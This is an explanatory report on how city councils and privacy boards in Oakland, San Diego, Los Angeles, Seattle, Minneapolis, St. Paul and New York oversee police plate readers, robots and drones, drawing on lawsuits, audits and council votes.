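Licence plate readers caused the longest conflict between the privacy commission and the police. In 2021 the department had 35 of them on patrol cars. The readers photograph passing plates, alert officers to stolen or wanted vehicles, and store the time and place of each sighting for later searches. Police told the commission that the readers had helped in human trafficking cases, in finding missing people and in the arrest of two homicide suspects.

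Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, had reason to worry about errors too. In 2019 two sheriff's deputies from a neighbouring county drew their guns on him and his brother after a camera wrongly identified their rental car as stolen.

That year Hofer asked the Oakland police for records of who had used the plate database and why. They told him to file a public records request, although he chaired an official city commission. He filed one but did not get everything he had asked for. In its 2016 policy on the readers, the department had promised audits, but in February 2021 it admitted that it had done none for 2016, 2017 or 2018, according to Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021).

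The commission recommended that the council suspend the license plate readers for two years. In May, a council committee instead ordered the police to hand over the missing information. At an August meeting, the police produced reports for 2019 and 2020. The reports showed that the department was keeping plate data for two years, though its own policy required deletion after six months, and was giving the FBI access that the policy didn't allow.

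Although he chaired a city commission, Hofer sued in September 2021 as a private citizen and as head of Secure Justice, a civil liberties organisation. The commission could not compel the police to hand over documents, but the ordinance gave everyone the right to sue.

Police said that 147 emails proved the value of keeping data for a long time, but Secure Justice alleged that they had turned over only some of them. According to the plaintiffs, most of the searches in the emails they received took place within 48 hours of an incident, and only one email showed that the data had helped an investigation. If so, that undermines the case for keeping data for two years, though the plaintiffs had only a partial set to read.

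The petition also challenged two drone flights police made under the emergency exception. In January 2020 they used a drone to light up the outside of a building during a planned search with a warrant. That June they flew one over several streets to look for a missing 12-year-old girl, who later turned up safe. The first complaint is stronger, because police who have time to get a warrant usually have time to plan their equipment. Many people would call a missing child an emergency, though the petition said the police report identified no imminent threat to her. Secure Justice did not object to using drones in real emergencies, but it wanted reports that would let the commission check whether there had been one.

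Another allegation concerned ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. The policy allowed only Oakland police to use the system and required outside agencies to justify each request in writing, but agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had their own logins. A police official said that a task force agreement approved by the council covered the agents' access. Secure Justice replied that the agreement never mentioned ShotSpotter.

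The police and the city attorney declined to comment to The Oaklandside because of the lawsuit. Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, did not think departments were trying to thwart the commission. He attributed the problems to "missteps and misunderstandings" among staff who were still learning what they had to submit and when, and called the work "a heavy lift".

The volunteer commissioners could do little to tell mistakes from obstruction. The commission had no full-time staff, and DeVries, the only city employee assigned to it, had other duties. Unlike the Police Commission, it had no lawyer of its own and no inspector general to help it review documents. Secure Justice alleged that the city attorney's office had refused since 2017 to give the commission legal advice. Reem Suleiman, a commissioner since 2016, asked what use the commission was if it had to judge technology on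 incomplete or inaccurate information. Two of her colleagues privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest.

Seattle had a privacy staff of 18, three of whom worked full-time on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer concluded that Oakland's model could not work anywhere without an inspector general who could examine the data on the volunteers' behalf. New York had such an auditor, though its council had no vote. When Oakland's council voted, it relied on the police for most of its facts.

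In October 2022, while the lawsuit was pending, the council unanimously approved a compromise on the plate readers. It cut the retention period from two years to six months, required quarterly reports and gave the police $16,000 for software to produce them, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries*. The need for new software suggests that some earlier reports were missing for technical reasons. Sheng Thao, the council member who brokered the deal, thanked both the police chief and Hofer in the City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022).

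### The settlement and the second lawsuit

The city settled Hofer's case in 2024 and promised to follow a revised order on plate readers. In November 2025 he and Secure Justice sued again, claiming that police had broken the revised rules "from the first day", according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025).

By then Oakland had a new, much larger system from Flock Safety. In their petition, the plaintiffs alleged that audit logs showed millions of searches by outside agencies, and that some of the data had reached federal and out-of-state police in violation of SB 34, a California law on plate readers. They also accused police of misleading the council by claiming that only ShotSpotter could provide gunshot detection, so that the city could skip competitive bidding. They asked the court to stop Oakland from using plate readers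 altogether. The city had not responded publicly when the Vanguard reported the case, and these remain one side's claims.

Oakland police had already denied a similar accusation in July 2025, after a newspaper reported that they had given license plate data to ICE. The department said in its *OPD Response to San Francisco Standard Article* (2025) that none of its members had been involved in the alleged sharing. Even if that is true, ICE may still have obtained the data, because outside agencies with access to the database could search it themselves.

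A police audit found a case of this. According to minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026), a regional intelligence centre made 374 searches of Oakland's Flock data between October 2024 and November 2025. Police determined that 226 were related to the ATF. The centre had also let another intelligence network run searches through its account, and police concluded that some of those searches violated SB 34. The police cut off the centre's access in November 2025 and later refused to restore it.

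This supports part of the lawsuit's account, since unlawful searches did occur after the settlement. It also shows that the police audited their data and acted on what they found, which they had failed to do from 2016 to 2018. But the commission did not receive this report until July 2026, eight months after police revoked the access. The commission asked for more detail in the next annual report.

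### The commission in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Oakland police wanted to connect hundreds of privately owned cameras to the Flock system, which already had 292 plate readers. The commission voted 4 to 2 against the policy allowing this, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Members were worried because Flock data had been used in immigration-related searches elsewhere. Police assured them that state and city law prohibited sharing Oakland's data for such searches.

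The council sided with the police. In December, after a sharp debate over privacy, it approved a $2.25 million Flock contract by 7 votes to 1, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). But the city had still not signed the contract by August 2026, according to the local reporter known as the Oakland Observer, who said in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) that police had confirmed this to him.

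The commission did not routinely oppose police technology. Minutes published by the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) show that its vice chair moved to accept the police report on drones for 2024, and Hofer added that the benefits outweighed the cost. At the same meeting, members unanimously approved a batch of other reports but held back the one on the ATF.

Hofer had left the commission by November 2025, and two of its nine seats were vacant, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025). The membership list for September 2026 had only six names. The commission needs five members present to do business, so two absences among six members can stop a meeting. In July 2026 exactly five attended. If the commission cannot meet for 90 days, a department can take its proposal to the council without the commission's recommendation, so vacancies weaken the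 review without any vote to do so.

The mayor proposed two new members that summer. In a comment posted with the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission*, a resident objected that both worked for the same company and that one was in a leadership role over the other. Neither name was on the September list.

Even so, the commission still reviews police technology. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June includes reports on the thermal cameras in police helicopters and a revised policy on plate readers. In September the commission was due to review agreements with two federal task forces and a draft policy on extracting data from cars. That draft would normally require a search warrant and limit the storage of irrelevant data to 30 days. Volunteers can usefully examine such details before a council vote.

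They may soon have to decide a larger question about drones, because Oakland police want a drone as first responder programme, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Oakland police discuss plans to expand drone usage*. Daza-Quiroz, now an acting deputy chief, leads the department's drone work and argues that sending drones first could reduce contact between police and residents. The ordinance requires approval for using existing technology in a new way, so police would probably need the council's vote even if they flew the drones they already had.

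### San Diego's streetlights and the backlog

San Diego's ordinance also began with a surveillance network, but the city had already installed this one. In 2016 its council agreed to put energy-saving lamps in thousands of streetlights and sensors on more than 3,000 of them. Officials presented the sensors as a way to study traffic and parking. The sensors included cameras, and in 2018 police began using the footage in criminal investigations without a council vote on that use. Many residents learned of it only in 2019. After a campaign by a coalition of community groups, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras turned off in September 2020 until the city had rules for them.

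The council gave unanimous preliminary support to a surveillance ordinance that November but did not adopt the final version until 2022. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board has nine volunteer members, like Oakland's commission, and reviews an impact report and a draft policy before the council votes.

The two cities differed mainly in how they treated equipment they already had. San Diego gave departments one year to get approval for all of it. City staff counted more than 300 technologies that might need review, or about 25 a month for a board that was just starting its work. In 2023 the council extended the deadline by three years, which still required more than eight reviews a month. At Oakland's minimum pace of one policy a month, 300 would take 25 years.

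When the board disagreed with the police, it had little more power than Oakland's commission. In 2023 the department proposed a new network of 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. The board opposed it, but the council approved it.

In early 2024 the council also narrowed the ordinance, at the urging of Mayor Todd Gloria's administration, so that fewer technologies would need the full process. City officials argued that the original definition was so broad that it included routine tools with little effect on privacy, and that waiting for reviews could disrupt city services and police work. Supporters of the original law feared that the exemptions would also cover technology that deserved public scrutiny. It is unclear how much of the backlog the city had cleared by the extended deadline in 2026.

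San Diego was right that its first timetable was unworkable. Volunteers cannot carefully read 300 impact reports in a year, and rushed approvals do not protect anyone. But a city can reduce the load and still review the technologies that matter most. Oakland requires old equipment to be ranked by its threat to civil liberties, so a license plate reader comes before a parking sensor. In 2021, the Oakland City Council amended its ordinance to exempt police dispatch and records systems, which it judged to pose no significant risk to civil liberties. It also let departments with an approved policy replace equipment without another vote. The privacy commission had worked on these changes with city staff. The same amendment banned predictive policing software and extended an earlier ban on facial recognition to other remote biometric surveillance.

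The volume of paperwork also doesn't explain the worst failures in Oakland. The police had promised in their own policy to audit the plate readers and delete the data after six months. They could have kept both promises no matter how many other technologies were waiting for review.

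## Los Angeles, San Diego and Seattle: robots paid for by donors and grants

A council that dislikes a police robot can usually refuse to pay for it, but this gives it much less control when someone else offers the money. New York's police bought their second and third robot dogs with forfeited assets, and the council had no vote on the purchase. Councils have more say over gifts and grants than over forfeited assets, because a city normally has to accept them formally. The councils of Los Angeles, San Diego and Seattle all voted before their police got a new robot with outside money.

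By the time of such a vote, though, the police have chosen the machine and a donor or a federal agency has agreed to pay for it, so voting no saves the city very little. A gift also removes most of Pusic and Garon's cost argument against robot dogs. Members who still object have to argue about surveillance, force or trust in the police, which are harder to quantify.

### The gift in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Foundation is a non-profit that raises private money for the city's police. It has given the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) more than $44 million since 1998, according to its website, as reported by LAist. The foundation offered to buy the department a Spot robot worth about $278,000. The city's civilian police commission approved the robot's use on 8 November 2022, more than six months before the council decided whether to accept it.

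A council committee backed the gift 4 to 1 in early 2023, but the full council postponed its decision at a meeting where many residents objected. When the council took it up again on 23 May, people spoke against the robot for more than an hour, according to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'* (2023). Tat's *Robot dog named ‘Spot’ to be donated to LAPD* reports that activists expected police to use it for illegal surveillance, while supporters said it would save lives in standoffs and around explosives. One opponent quoted by LAist said public housing was among the first places where police had used such robots.

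The council accepted the gift by 8 votes to 4, with Heather Hutt, Curren Price, Nithya Raman and Hugo Soto-Martínez voting no. The offer would have expired if the council had not accepted it, according to CBS News' *Los Angeles approves $278,000 robot police dog despite "grave concerns"*. Such a deadline puts pressure on undecided members, because asking for more time could lose the city a free robot.

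The opposition did win conditions. Katy Yaroslavsky, who voted for the gift, added an amendment that required the police to report every quarter on how they had used the robot, what had happened and any problems. The council also kept the power to change the policy or suspend the robot's use. In LAPD's *“QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle NR23126lr* (2023), a statement issued the same day, police limited the robot to a few kinds of incident, including active shooters, hostage-takings, barricaded suspects, suspected explosives, hazardous materials and natural disasters. They also ruled out weapons. (The initials in the title are the department's name for the robot dog.)

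### What the Los Angeles police did with it

Police used the robot at least seven times between August 2023 and June 2025. An officer operated it remotely, and each deployment needed approval from the commander at the scene and from the head of the counter-terrorism bureau or a deputy. This means people outside the SWAT team, which runs the robot, decide whether to use it.

The first reported use of the robot dog is the best evidence for the police's case. In August 2023 a wounded, armed man was holed up in a Koreatown strip mall, and one of the department's older wheeled robots could not do the job. Hayes (2023) reports in *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using* that the robot dog approached him and took away two weapons lying nearby, so officers could arrest him safely. NBC Los Angeles reported that police used it twice more between October and December, once to watch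 a man suspected of firing into his neighbour's apartment and once to try to contain a gun while negotiating with a man on a bus.

The next four uses are in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Inspection for 2024* (2025), a report by the police chief that covers July 2024 to June 2025.

- 2 September 2024, North Hollywood: after a police shooting, SWAT officers with a search warrant looked for further suspects. The robot opened the front door and went down a hallway, but its gripper camera developed a fault and it could not open the next door. Officers finished the search with a police dog and found nobody.
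- 21 December 2024, Hollywood: police were looking for a man wanted for an assault with a sword. They sent the robot into the apartment next door, which they thought he had entered through a window. Its thermal camera picked up possible body heat under a pile of belongings in a bedroom closet, and the man came out during the search.
- 11 February 2025, Harbor area: the robot searched around a shed where police thought an armed man was hiding. He came out with a pistol, and the operator kept him in view until he fled. Police arrested him later.
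- 27 March 2025, South Figueroa Street: a man had pointed a rifle at pedestrians and then barricaded himself in an apartment, where police shot at him. They sent the robot in after they had arrested him, to check the way for officers.

For every use except the Hollywood search, the chief said that obstacles outside, or clothes and debris on the floor, would have hindered a tracked robot. These reasons are sensible, and nothing in the report suggests that police used the robot for patrols or protests. They also did not use it on a suspected bomb that year. In practice, police use it to search places where an armed person might be hiding, which is useful but also takes its cameras into homes.

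The Hollywood search shows why that might bother people. The apartment belonged to a neighbour, and officers got approval for the robot before they learned that the suspect might be there. A court could well have excused an urgent search for an armed man, but the chief's account does not mention a warrant, the neighbour's consent or whether police kept any images. A council member who had voted for the robot with surveillance in mind would want those details.

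In September 2024 the council also reduced its requirement from quarterly reports to two a year, but the document that the police commission sent it on 3 October 2025 covers a full 12 months. Unless police sent something in between, the council learned of the North Hollywood search 13 months after it happened. The department was assessing itself when its chief concluded that every deployment had followed the rules and that the tracking system was effective. Still, Los Angeles residents can read what the robot did, where and on whose authority, which is more than New York's police have published about theirs.

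### San Diego's armoured loader

San Diego's new police robot is much larger than Spot. The TAC-CAT, short for tactical custom armored track loader, is built on the chassis of a small loader like those farmers use to move earth. An officer can drive it from inside or remotely. It has a claw that can break through doors and walls, and it can release gas, which police say is safer than throwing canisters by hand (Garrick, *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT*). Police also want it for floods, wildfires and rescues where ordinary vehicles cannot go.

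The city's surveillance ordinance required an impact report and a use policy because the machine carries cameras. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2026) opens by describing a compact robot that can go into places "too dangerous, too small, or too unstable for personnel". That description fits a throwable robot better than this machine, which is an armoured vehicle with a seat in it. The report mentions breaching barriers and "deploying chemical agents" only once, in a sentence about the machine's purpose. The section on impact is mostly about filming bystanders. Police don't discuss the effects on a family whose wall the claw knocks down, or on people in the next apartment when gas spreads.

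The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2026) gives more detail about the cameras. The robot has five, three of them on the claw, and all can see in the dark. They record only if the operator switches recording on and a SWAT supervisor agrees. Police state in the impact report that the robot cannot record sound, but the policy refers to captured "video and/or audio". The SWAT commander or another member of the team approves each use, whereas in Los Angeles someone above the team decides. The policy describes the yearly audits as independent, but a planning division of the police department carries them out.

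Residents said little about any of this. On 26 November 2025, the day before Thanksgiving, police posted a notice for meetings in all nine council districts at 3 p.m. on Thursday 4 December. Three people came, none of them asked a question, and nobody commented online. The timing probably kept some people away, but police also published the documents and a video, and few San Diegans may have minded.

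San Diego's volunteer Privacy Advisory Board, which had opposed the streetlight cameras in 2023, raised no objection to the robot. Its *Board Recommendation for San Diego Police Department’s Surveillance Use Policy* (2026) is a single sentence approving the robot on the basis of the two police documents.

In the impact report, police put the cost at $365,000 and said only that the money came from "private donated funds". The San Diego City Council's *Adyenda ng Konseho* (2026), the Tagalog edition of the agenda for 7 July, lists one resolution to approve the technology under the surveillance ordinance and another to accept $377,274.16 from the donor, the San Diego SWAT Association. City staff had added the item six days earlier and placed it on the consent list, for business the council considers routine. Members of the public had one minute each to comment.

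The council approved it unanimously, and most of the remarks Garrick reported were praise. Raul Campillo said the machine would make officers and civilians safer, and Jennifer Campbell called it "a very well-thought-out idea". Sean Elo-Rivera, the most cautious member in Garrick's report, said he would not have voted for it without the privacy board's support. The board had relied on the police department's own description, so he was indirectly relying on it too.

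In 2025 police borrowed a TAC-CAT from Riverside County during a 31-hour standoff with a gunman in a house in the south of the city. They left the standoff out of the impact report's section on the technology's track record. Council members would have learned more from an account of what the machine did there, and what it broke, than from the report's general praise for armoured vehicles.

Questions about the claw and the gas may have belonged in the yearly review of military equipment under AB 481. San Diego City Council's *The People's Business* (2026) lists that review on the council's agenda for the day before, but it is unclear whether the TAC-CAT came up. If it didn't, San Diego approved the machine, which can break down a wall, based mainly on a review of its cameras.

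San Diego also has to pay for the donated robot's upkeep. Officials expect this to cost less than $10,000 a year, although the impact report's estimate is up to $25,000 if police use the robot heavily. The city has agreed to share it with other agencies in the county, which could increase its hours of use.

### Seattle's grant

Seattle's police have used outside money to buy bomb squad robots. One, the Telemax HYBRID, cost about $350,000, which came from a federal grant and a $70,000 match from donors, according to the Seattle Police Foundation's *Arson Bomb Squad Robot*. Later, in April 2026, the city council approved funding from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that paid for a Spot. The Spot cost $360,000, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026).

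Few people seem to have noticed until November. The department wrote about the robot on its website on 10 November and showed it to the press a few days later, which KIRO 7 covered in *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). By then, plans for a second robot were already under way, according to Detective Shane Weatherford, a police spokesman.

The bomb squad has a good case for its first Spot, which can climb stairs and is lighter than the squad's five other robots, all of which run on treads. An operator almost a mile away can have Spot open a door, pick up a suspected bomb and put it in a safe container. But police have not disclosed how often they have used it, why they need a second one or how they will pay for it. They justified the purchase in a city record by citing "critical gaps" in equipment for detecting dangerous objects and preventing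 terrorism, but did not specify the gaps. If the second robot costs as much as the first, the two would cost $720,000. Los Angeles's council accepted its police department's robot only on the condition that police disclose how often they use it.

Federal grants can bundle robots with other spending, which helps to explain the lack of debate. In 2022 Seattle's council delayed and then approved a homeland security grant that included "tactical robots". The same package contained $500,000 for analysts at a state intelligence centre, $240,000 for regional planning and $147,000 for a manager, according to Capitol Hill Seattle (2022). A member who objects to one robot has to get it taken out or vote against the rest of the package too. It is not clear how the 2026 grant was divided.

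It is also unclear whether Seattle applied its surveillance ordinance to Spot. TechSpot reports that the council approved the money after an assessment of the robot's privacy and security risks. The assessment may have followed the ordinance's full procedure, which includes an impact report and a vote on the technology itself, or it may have been a shorter check by city staff.

If the city decided that the ordinance did not apply, it probably reasoned that a bomb robot has cameras to help an operator steer it and examine packages, not to watch people. That would be a fair reading for a robot that only handles suspicious parcels, but a much weaker one if police sent Spot after a barricaded suspect, as Los Angeles does, because they would then be using the same camera to search someone's bedroom. Whether the ordinance applies should depend on how police use the robot, which residents can't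 check while police decline to describe it.

Seattle police say that Spot doesn't use facial recognition or make independent decisions with AI, and that it can't carry weapons. The last claim is too strong, because the robot has an arm that can pick up a bomb, and Dallas police killed a man by putting explosive on a robot's arm. Pusic and Garon note that Boston Dynamics promised in 2022 not to weaponise its general-purpose robots or help others to do so. That promise doesn't make arming Spot physically impossible, and a written ban from the council would be a stronger safeguard.

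### Does outside money weaken control?

The three cities give a mixed answer, and a few others help to fill it in.

| City | Price | Who paid | Council's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2023 | $277,917 | Police foundation | Accepted 8–4, with regular reports |
| Austin, 2025 | Up to $304,619 | Federal grant for $250,000, police budget for the rest | Approved |
| Wichita, 2026 | $340,000 | Unclear | Approved 4–3, one robot instead of two, with reports |
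| Seattle, 2026 | $360,000 | FEMA grant | Approved the funding |
| San Diego, 2026 | $377,274 | SWAT association | Approved unanimously |

Police in Wichita, Kansas, asked for two robot dogs, one for the SWAT team and one for the bomb squad, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Wichita Approves Purchase of Robotic Police Dog “Spot” for Bomb Squad Use* (2026). After weeks of debate, the council paid for only one, mainly because of the budget, and gave it to the bomb squad. *Kan. City OKs $340K Robot Dog for Police After Narrow Council Vote* reports that the council also required data on the robot's use and effectiveness. The objection to the cost also kept the SWAT team from getting a robot, which worries civil liberties groups more than bomb squad use does. The council would probably have decided differently if a donor had offered both robots free.

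Outside money seems to have sped up purchases elsewhere. In Austin, where a federal grant covered 82% of the price, the council went ahead despite a resident's request for a delay, according to Community Impact's *Austin City Council approves purchase of four-legged security robot* (2025). KUZZ's *Bakersfield Police* (2026) reported that Bakersfield, California, was due to receive more than $404,000 from its county for a Spot, and that police planned to buy it as soon as the council approved. Portland, Oregon, bought one with a FEMA grant in November 2024 and announced it the following January, according to the City of Portland.

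But Los Angeles is a counterexample. Its robot cost the city nothing to buy, yet the proposal still faced a delay, a long public hearing and four votes against, and it left the most detailed public record of the three. People there objected to the robot itself, so the price hardly mattered. They also knew what they were objecting to, because the council was voting on one named machine that New York's police had already made notorious. San Diego's council voted on one machine too, but hardly anyone outside the police had heard of a TAC-CAT. In Seattle the robot came with a grant. Outside money probably weakens control most when the vote on the money is the only vote, and when few people know what the money will buy.

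Funders can also influence where police use a technology. The Los Angeles Police Foundation later gave $2.1 million towards a drone programme, which the police commission approved unanimously, according to CBS News' *LAPD receives $2.1 million donation to expand drone program*. Another $1.8 million came from a grant to combat retail theft. Police plan to put docking stations at several shopping centres, partly because of that grant, according to LAist's *LAPD approves $2.1 million expansion of drone first responder program*. Shopping centres may be reasonable places for police drones, but the grant's terms influenced the choice, and a council that sees only the finished plan has less chance to suggest somewhere else.

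A council can vote before police seek the money, when no offer is about to expire, as the ACLU's model ordinance and AB 481 both require. It can also review its approval later and withdraw it, regardless of who paid. On 16 November 2026, San Diego's council ended the police department's authorisation for Flock plate readers and voted 5 to 2 to rescind the one for its streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The TAC-CAT will come up for the same yearly review.

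## Police drones in Minneapolis and St. Paul

In July 2026 the Minneapolis council considered an offer from Skydio, a Californian drone maker, to supply police with drones for 75 days at no charge. The police would use them as first responders to emergency calls.

Chula Vista, south of San Diego, started the country's first drone-as-first-responder programme in 2018, and other cities are still starting their own. Tucson's police and fire departments expect their new drones to reach a scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). Police in St. Paul and four other Minnesota cities already use Skydio's drones.

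### From the emergency call to the stored video

Police usually send a drone in response to a 911 call. In St. Paul, they do this for high-priority calls, according to the Saint Paul Police Department's *Public Safety Technology* page. New York's police also send drones to alerts from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots with microphones, so a flight can begin before anyone calls 911.

The drone sits in a rooftop dock. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, it can be in the air within 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Software steers it around obstacles and can fly it to the address. A pilot supervises from an operations centre that may be far away. New York's pilots work at Fort Totten in Queens and fly drones that launch from police buildings in Brooklyn, the Bronx and Manhattan.

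Federal aviation rules normally require the operator to keep the drone in sight, so a department needs a waiver to fly one out of sight. In 2024 New York still posted an officer on the roof to watch each flight, although police told the city's auditors that a new waiver had made this unnecessary.

The drone's settings and its pilot determine what the camera films on the way to a scene. Skydio told Minneapolis that its drones would keep their cameras pointed at the horizon until they arrived. LAist reports that pilots in Los Angeles switch the cameras on only at the scene.

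After it arrives, the drone streams video to dispatchers and, in New York, to officers' phones. The pilot chooses what to look at and can switch some of the flying back to the software. NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the department's current drone policy, describes three autonomous functions, which are circling a scene, flying a preset route, and using object recognition to follow a person or vehicle during a chase. A pilot must supervise all three. Officers interpret the video and decide whether to stop anyone.

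St. Paul deletes drone footage after seven days unless police need it, according to the Saint Paul Police Department's *Docked Drone Program* (2026). New York keeps its footage for 39 months. New York's docked drones can fly for about 30 minutes before they have to return. In Los Angeles, the video uploads automatically to the police evidence database after a flight.

### The court fight over Chula Vista's footage

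An important court case on who may see such video also came from Chula Vista. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, requested all the footage the city's police drones had recorded that March. The city refused, arguing that every video was a record of an investigation, which California law lets police withhold, and that blurring faces and number plates would take too much staff time. A trial judge sided with the city.

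A California appeals court rejected the blanket claim in *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023). It held that police may withhold video that is part of an investigation file, or that comes from a flight meant to find out whether someone was breaking the law, even if they never opened a file. But the exemption does not cover video from a flight that only established what help was needed, such as a response to a call about a stranded motorist or a mountain lion in a neighbourhood. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024, and the case went back to the trial court to sort the videos.

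The ruling binds only California, and police there still make the first judgment about which group a video belongs to. It also helps only if the video still exists. Under a seven-day rule like St. Paul's, a resident who wants to know what a drone filmed over her garden has a week to learn of the flight and ask. Keeping video for 39 months gives her more time, but it also gives police, prosecutors and hackers more time to view it. A city could reduce this conflict by deleting most video quickly, keeping a detailed public log of every flight, and preserving footage as soon as anyone complains.

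### The vote in Minneapolis

Minneapolis police already had drones and had used them in June to locate an armed man during an eight-hour standoff. In May 2026, they presented the plan for first responder drones to a council committee, which told staff to come back with costs and privacy safeguards, according to DroneXL (2026). Two drones, marked as police vehicles with red and blue lights, would fly from docks at Fire Station 14 in north Minneapolis. A public website would list each flight and the reason for it, and police would delete footage within seven days unless it was evidence.

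The main argument for the plan was speed. Police take an average of 7 minutes and 48 seconds to respond in north Minneapolis, according to *Minneapolis City Council rejects Skydio drone contract, citing past ICE sales* (Gupta, 2026). Skydio, the seller, estimated in its proposal that drones could have reached 4,643 of the highest-priority calls within two minutes, about 17% of all calls in the area. It is unclear whether this estimate allows for times when both drones would have been busy or charging. The response times are also not directly comparable, because an officer can stop a fight or treat a wound, while a drone provides only video.

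St. Paul's docked drones had flown almost 600 missions since 30 May and had helped to locate at least 45 people and make 46 arrests, according to police figures in MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council rejects police drone contract with controversial Skydio* (2026). That is roughly one of each for every 13 flights. Police said the drones arrived within 90 seconds. The figures don't show how many of those people officers would have found anyway, which a council would need to know to judge the drones' value.

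Council member Jamison Whiting, a former police reform lawyer for the city, made the most careful case for the trial. He wrote in *7.16.26 Scorecard* (Whiting, 2026) that experts had consistently told him the best way to reduce fatal encounters was to have fewer tense ones. If a drone showed that reported gunshots were teenagers with fireworks, an officer racing to the call could slow down or turn back. He cited St. Paul data showing that 11% of calls with a drone did not need an officer. This would be a real benefit, though police still had to send someone to nearly nine in ten of those calls.

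*40 Speak Out, Zero in Favor* (Stern, 2026) reports that forty residents spoke against the trial at the public hearing on 8 July and nobody spoke for it. The committee still voted unanimously to send it to the full council. Residents also submitted 165 pages of written comments, most of them hostile.

Many people did not trust the Minneapolis police with more cameras. In 2023, after an investigation prompted by the murder of George Floyd, the federal Justice Department found that they had a pattern of bias and excessive force against Black and Native American residents. Opponents expected the drones to watch those residents' neighbourhoods. A few dozen people protested the day before the vote. *Protesters condemn proposed Minneapolis drone contract over surveillance concerns* (Gupta, 2026) quotes one organiser who doubted that the department could run a drone programme responsibly.

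Others objected to Skydio because it had sold a drone to ICE for $25,000 and the Israeli military also used its drones. Residents were especially sensitive about ICE because two of them, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, had died months earlier during a federal immigration operation in the city. Some residents remembered federal drones buzzing over their homes at night, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026). Council member Soren Stevenson thought it naive to believe that ICE would not get Skydio's data.

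A recent leak of police drone video from San Francisco made the privacy worries more concrete. In footage reported by Wired, a drone sent to a call about a prowler zoomed in on a young person wearing headphones on a roof, then flew away. Another, sent to a report of someone with a gun, focused on a drunk person on a pavement. Pointing the camera at the horizon on the way would not have protected either person, because the drones filmed them after arriving. A city's limits on access also cannot protect people once their video has leaked.

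The minority who wrote in favour of the plan complained about crime, illegal car-breaking yards and people dumping rubbish, and hoped drones would record offenders before they got away. Their frustration is understandable, but dumped rubbish is not an emergency, so some of them wanted the expansion that the plan's opponents feared.

The contract failed on 16 July when the council tied 6 to 6, with one member absent. Jamal Osman had supported the trial until he learned who else used Skydio's drones. He said he was still open to drones from a company that had no contracts with "militaries that are killing other people". LaTrisha Vetaw, who led the proposal, replied that the city could not consistently refuse every company that sold to a federal agency whose policies it opposed. Mayor Jacob Frey, who also wanted the trial, said that refusing it would send no message to Israel and would make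 it harder to keep residents safe.

The vote was therefore partly about the supplier. The trial would probably have passed if Osman had not objected to Skydio, and another company could make the same offer. Police also still have a reason to return to the council, because the proposal was also meant to replace their existing drones, made by the Chinese company DJI, which the federal government had barred from selling its products in the United States.

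### The grant in St. Paul

St. Paul police were already using drones. The city had three docks, one of them at police headquarters, and police wanted a $200,000 Justice Department grant to expand the programme with Skydio through the end of 2028, according to Combs (2026). Deputy Chief Kurt Hallstrom answered questions about the application at a council meeting on 2 September. At least two members did not want more drones, according to Power 104.7's *St. Paul City Council hesitant over grant application for police* (2026), and the council put off its decision for a week.

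The day before the council met again, police released a video of officers using a drone to help a child struggling in a pond. The rescue showed the drones' value, since an overhead camera can find a child in water faster than an officer walking the bank. One opponent, Wyatt Miller, called it a "disgrace" that police were using social media to lobby for the programme. Police are entitled to publicise a rescue, but residents had no comparable way to see the hundreds of flights that had worse outcomes or found nothing.

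On 9 September the St. Paul City Council withdrew a grant request for police drone expansion. Members said they would not support expansion until police had addressed their questions (MPR News, *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion*, 2026). The questions concerned surveillance, privacy and public trust (*St. Paul Leaders Halt Expansion of Police Drone Program*, 2026). The council had also voted unanimously to call for an end to the city's and county's contracts with the licence plate reader company Flock.

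The police already say that they fly docked drones only in response to calls for service, log each flight and don't use facial recognition. But the opening clause of their list of uses leaves room for others, so a council that wanted firm limits would have to write them itself.

The withdrawal stopped the expansion but left the existing docks in place. Miller welcomed the decision but said the community had not asked for the programme, and he wanted a public debate on all of it. Another resident, Sara Olson, complained that "we weren't asked if we wanted it". It is unclear whether the council ever held a separate vote on the docks. Neither city's council appears to have voted on police drones again by early December 2026.

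### New York's drones, without a vote

New York's council never had to approve its police drones, because the POST Act only requires disclosure. The police started with 14 drones in 2018 and had about 100 by November 2024. They also used them far more often, according to deployment figures in the audit by the New York City Department of Investigation.

| Deployments | 2022 | 2023 | January–September 2024 |
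|---|---|---|---|
| Drone as first responder | – | – | 1,715 |
| "Public safety, emergency, or other situation", with the chief of department's approval | 5 | 387 | 817 |
| All purposes | 136 | 540 | 2,871 |

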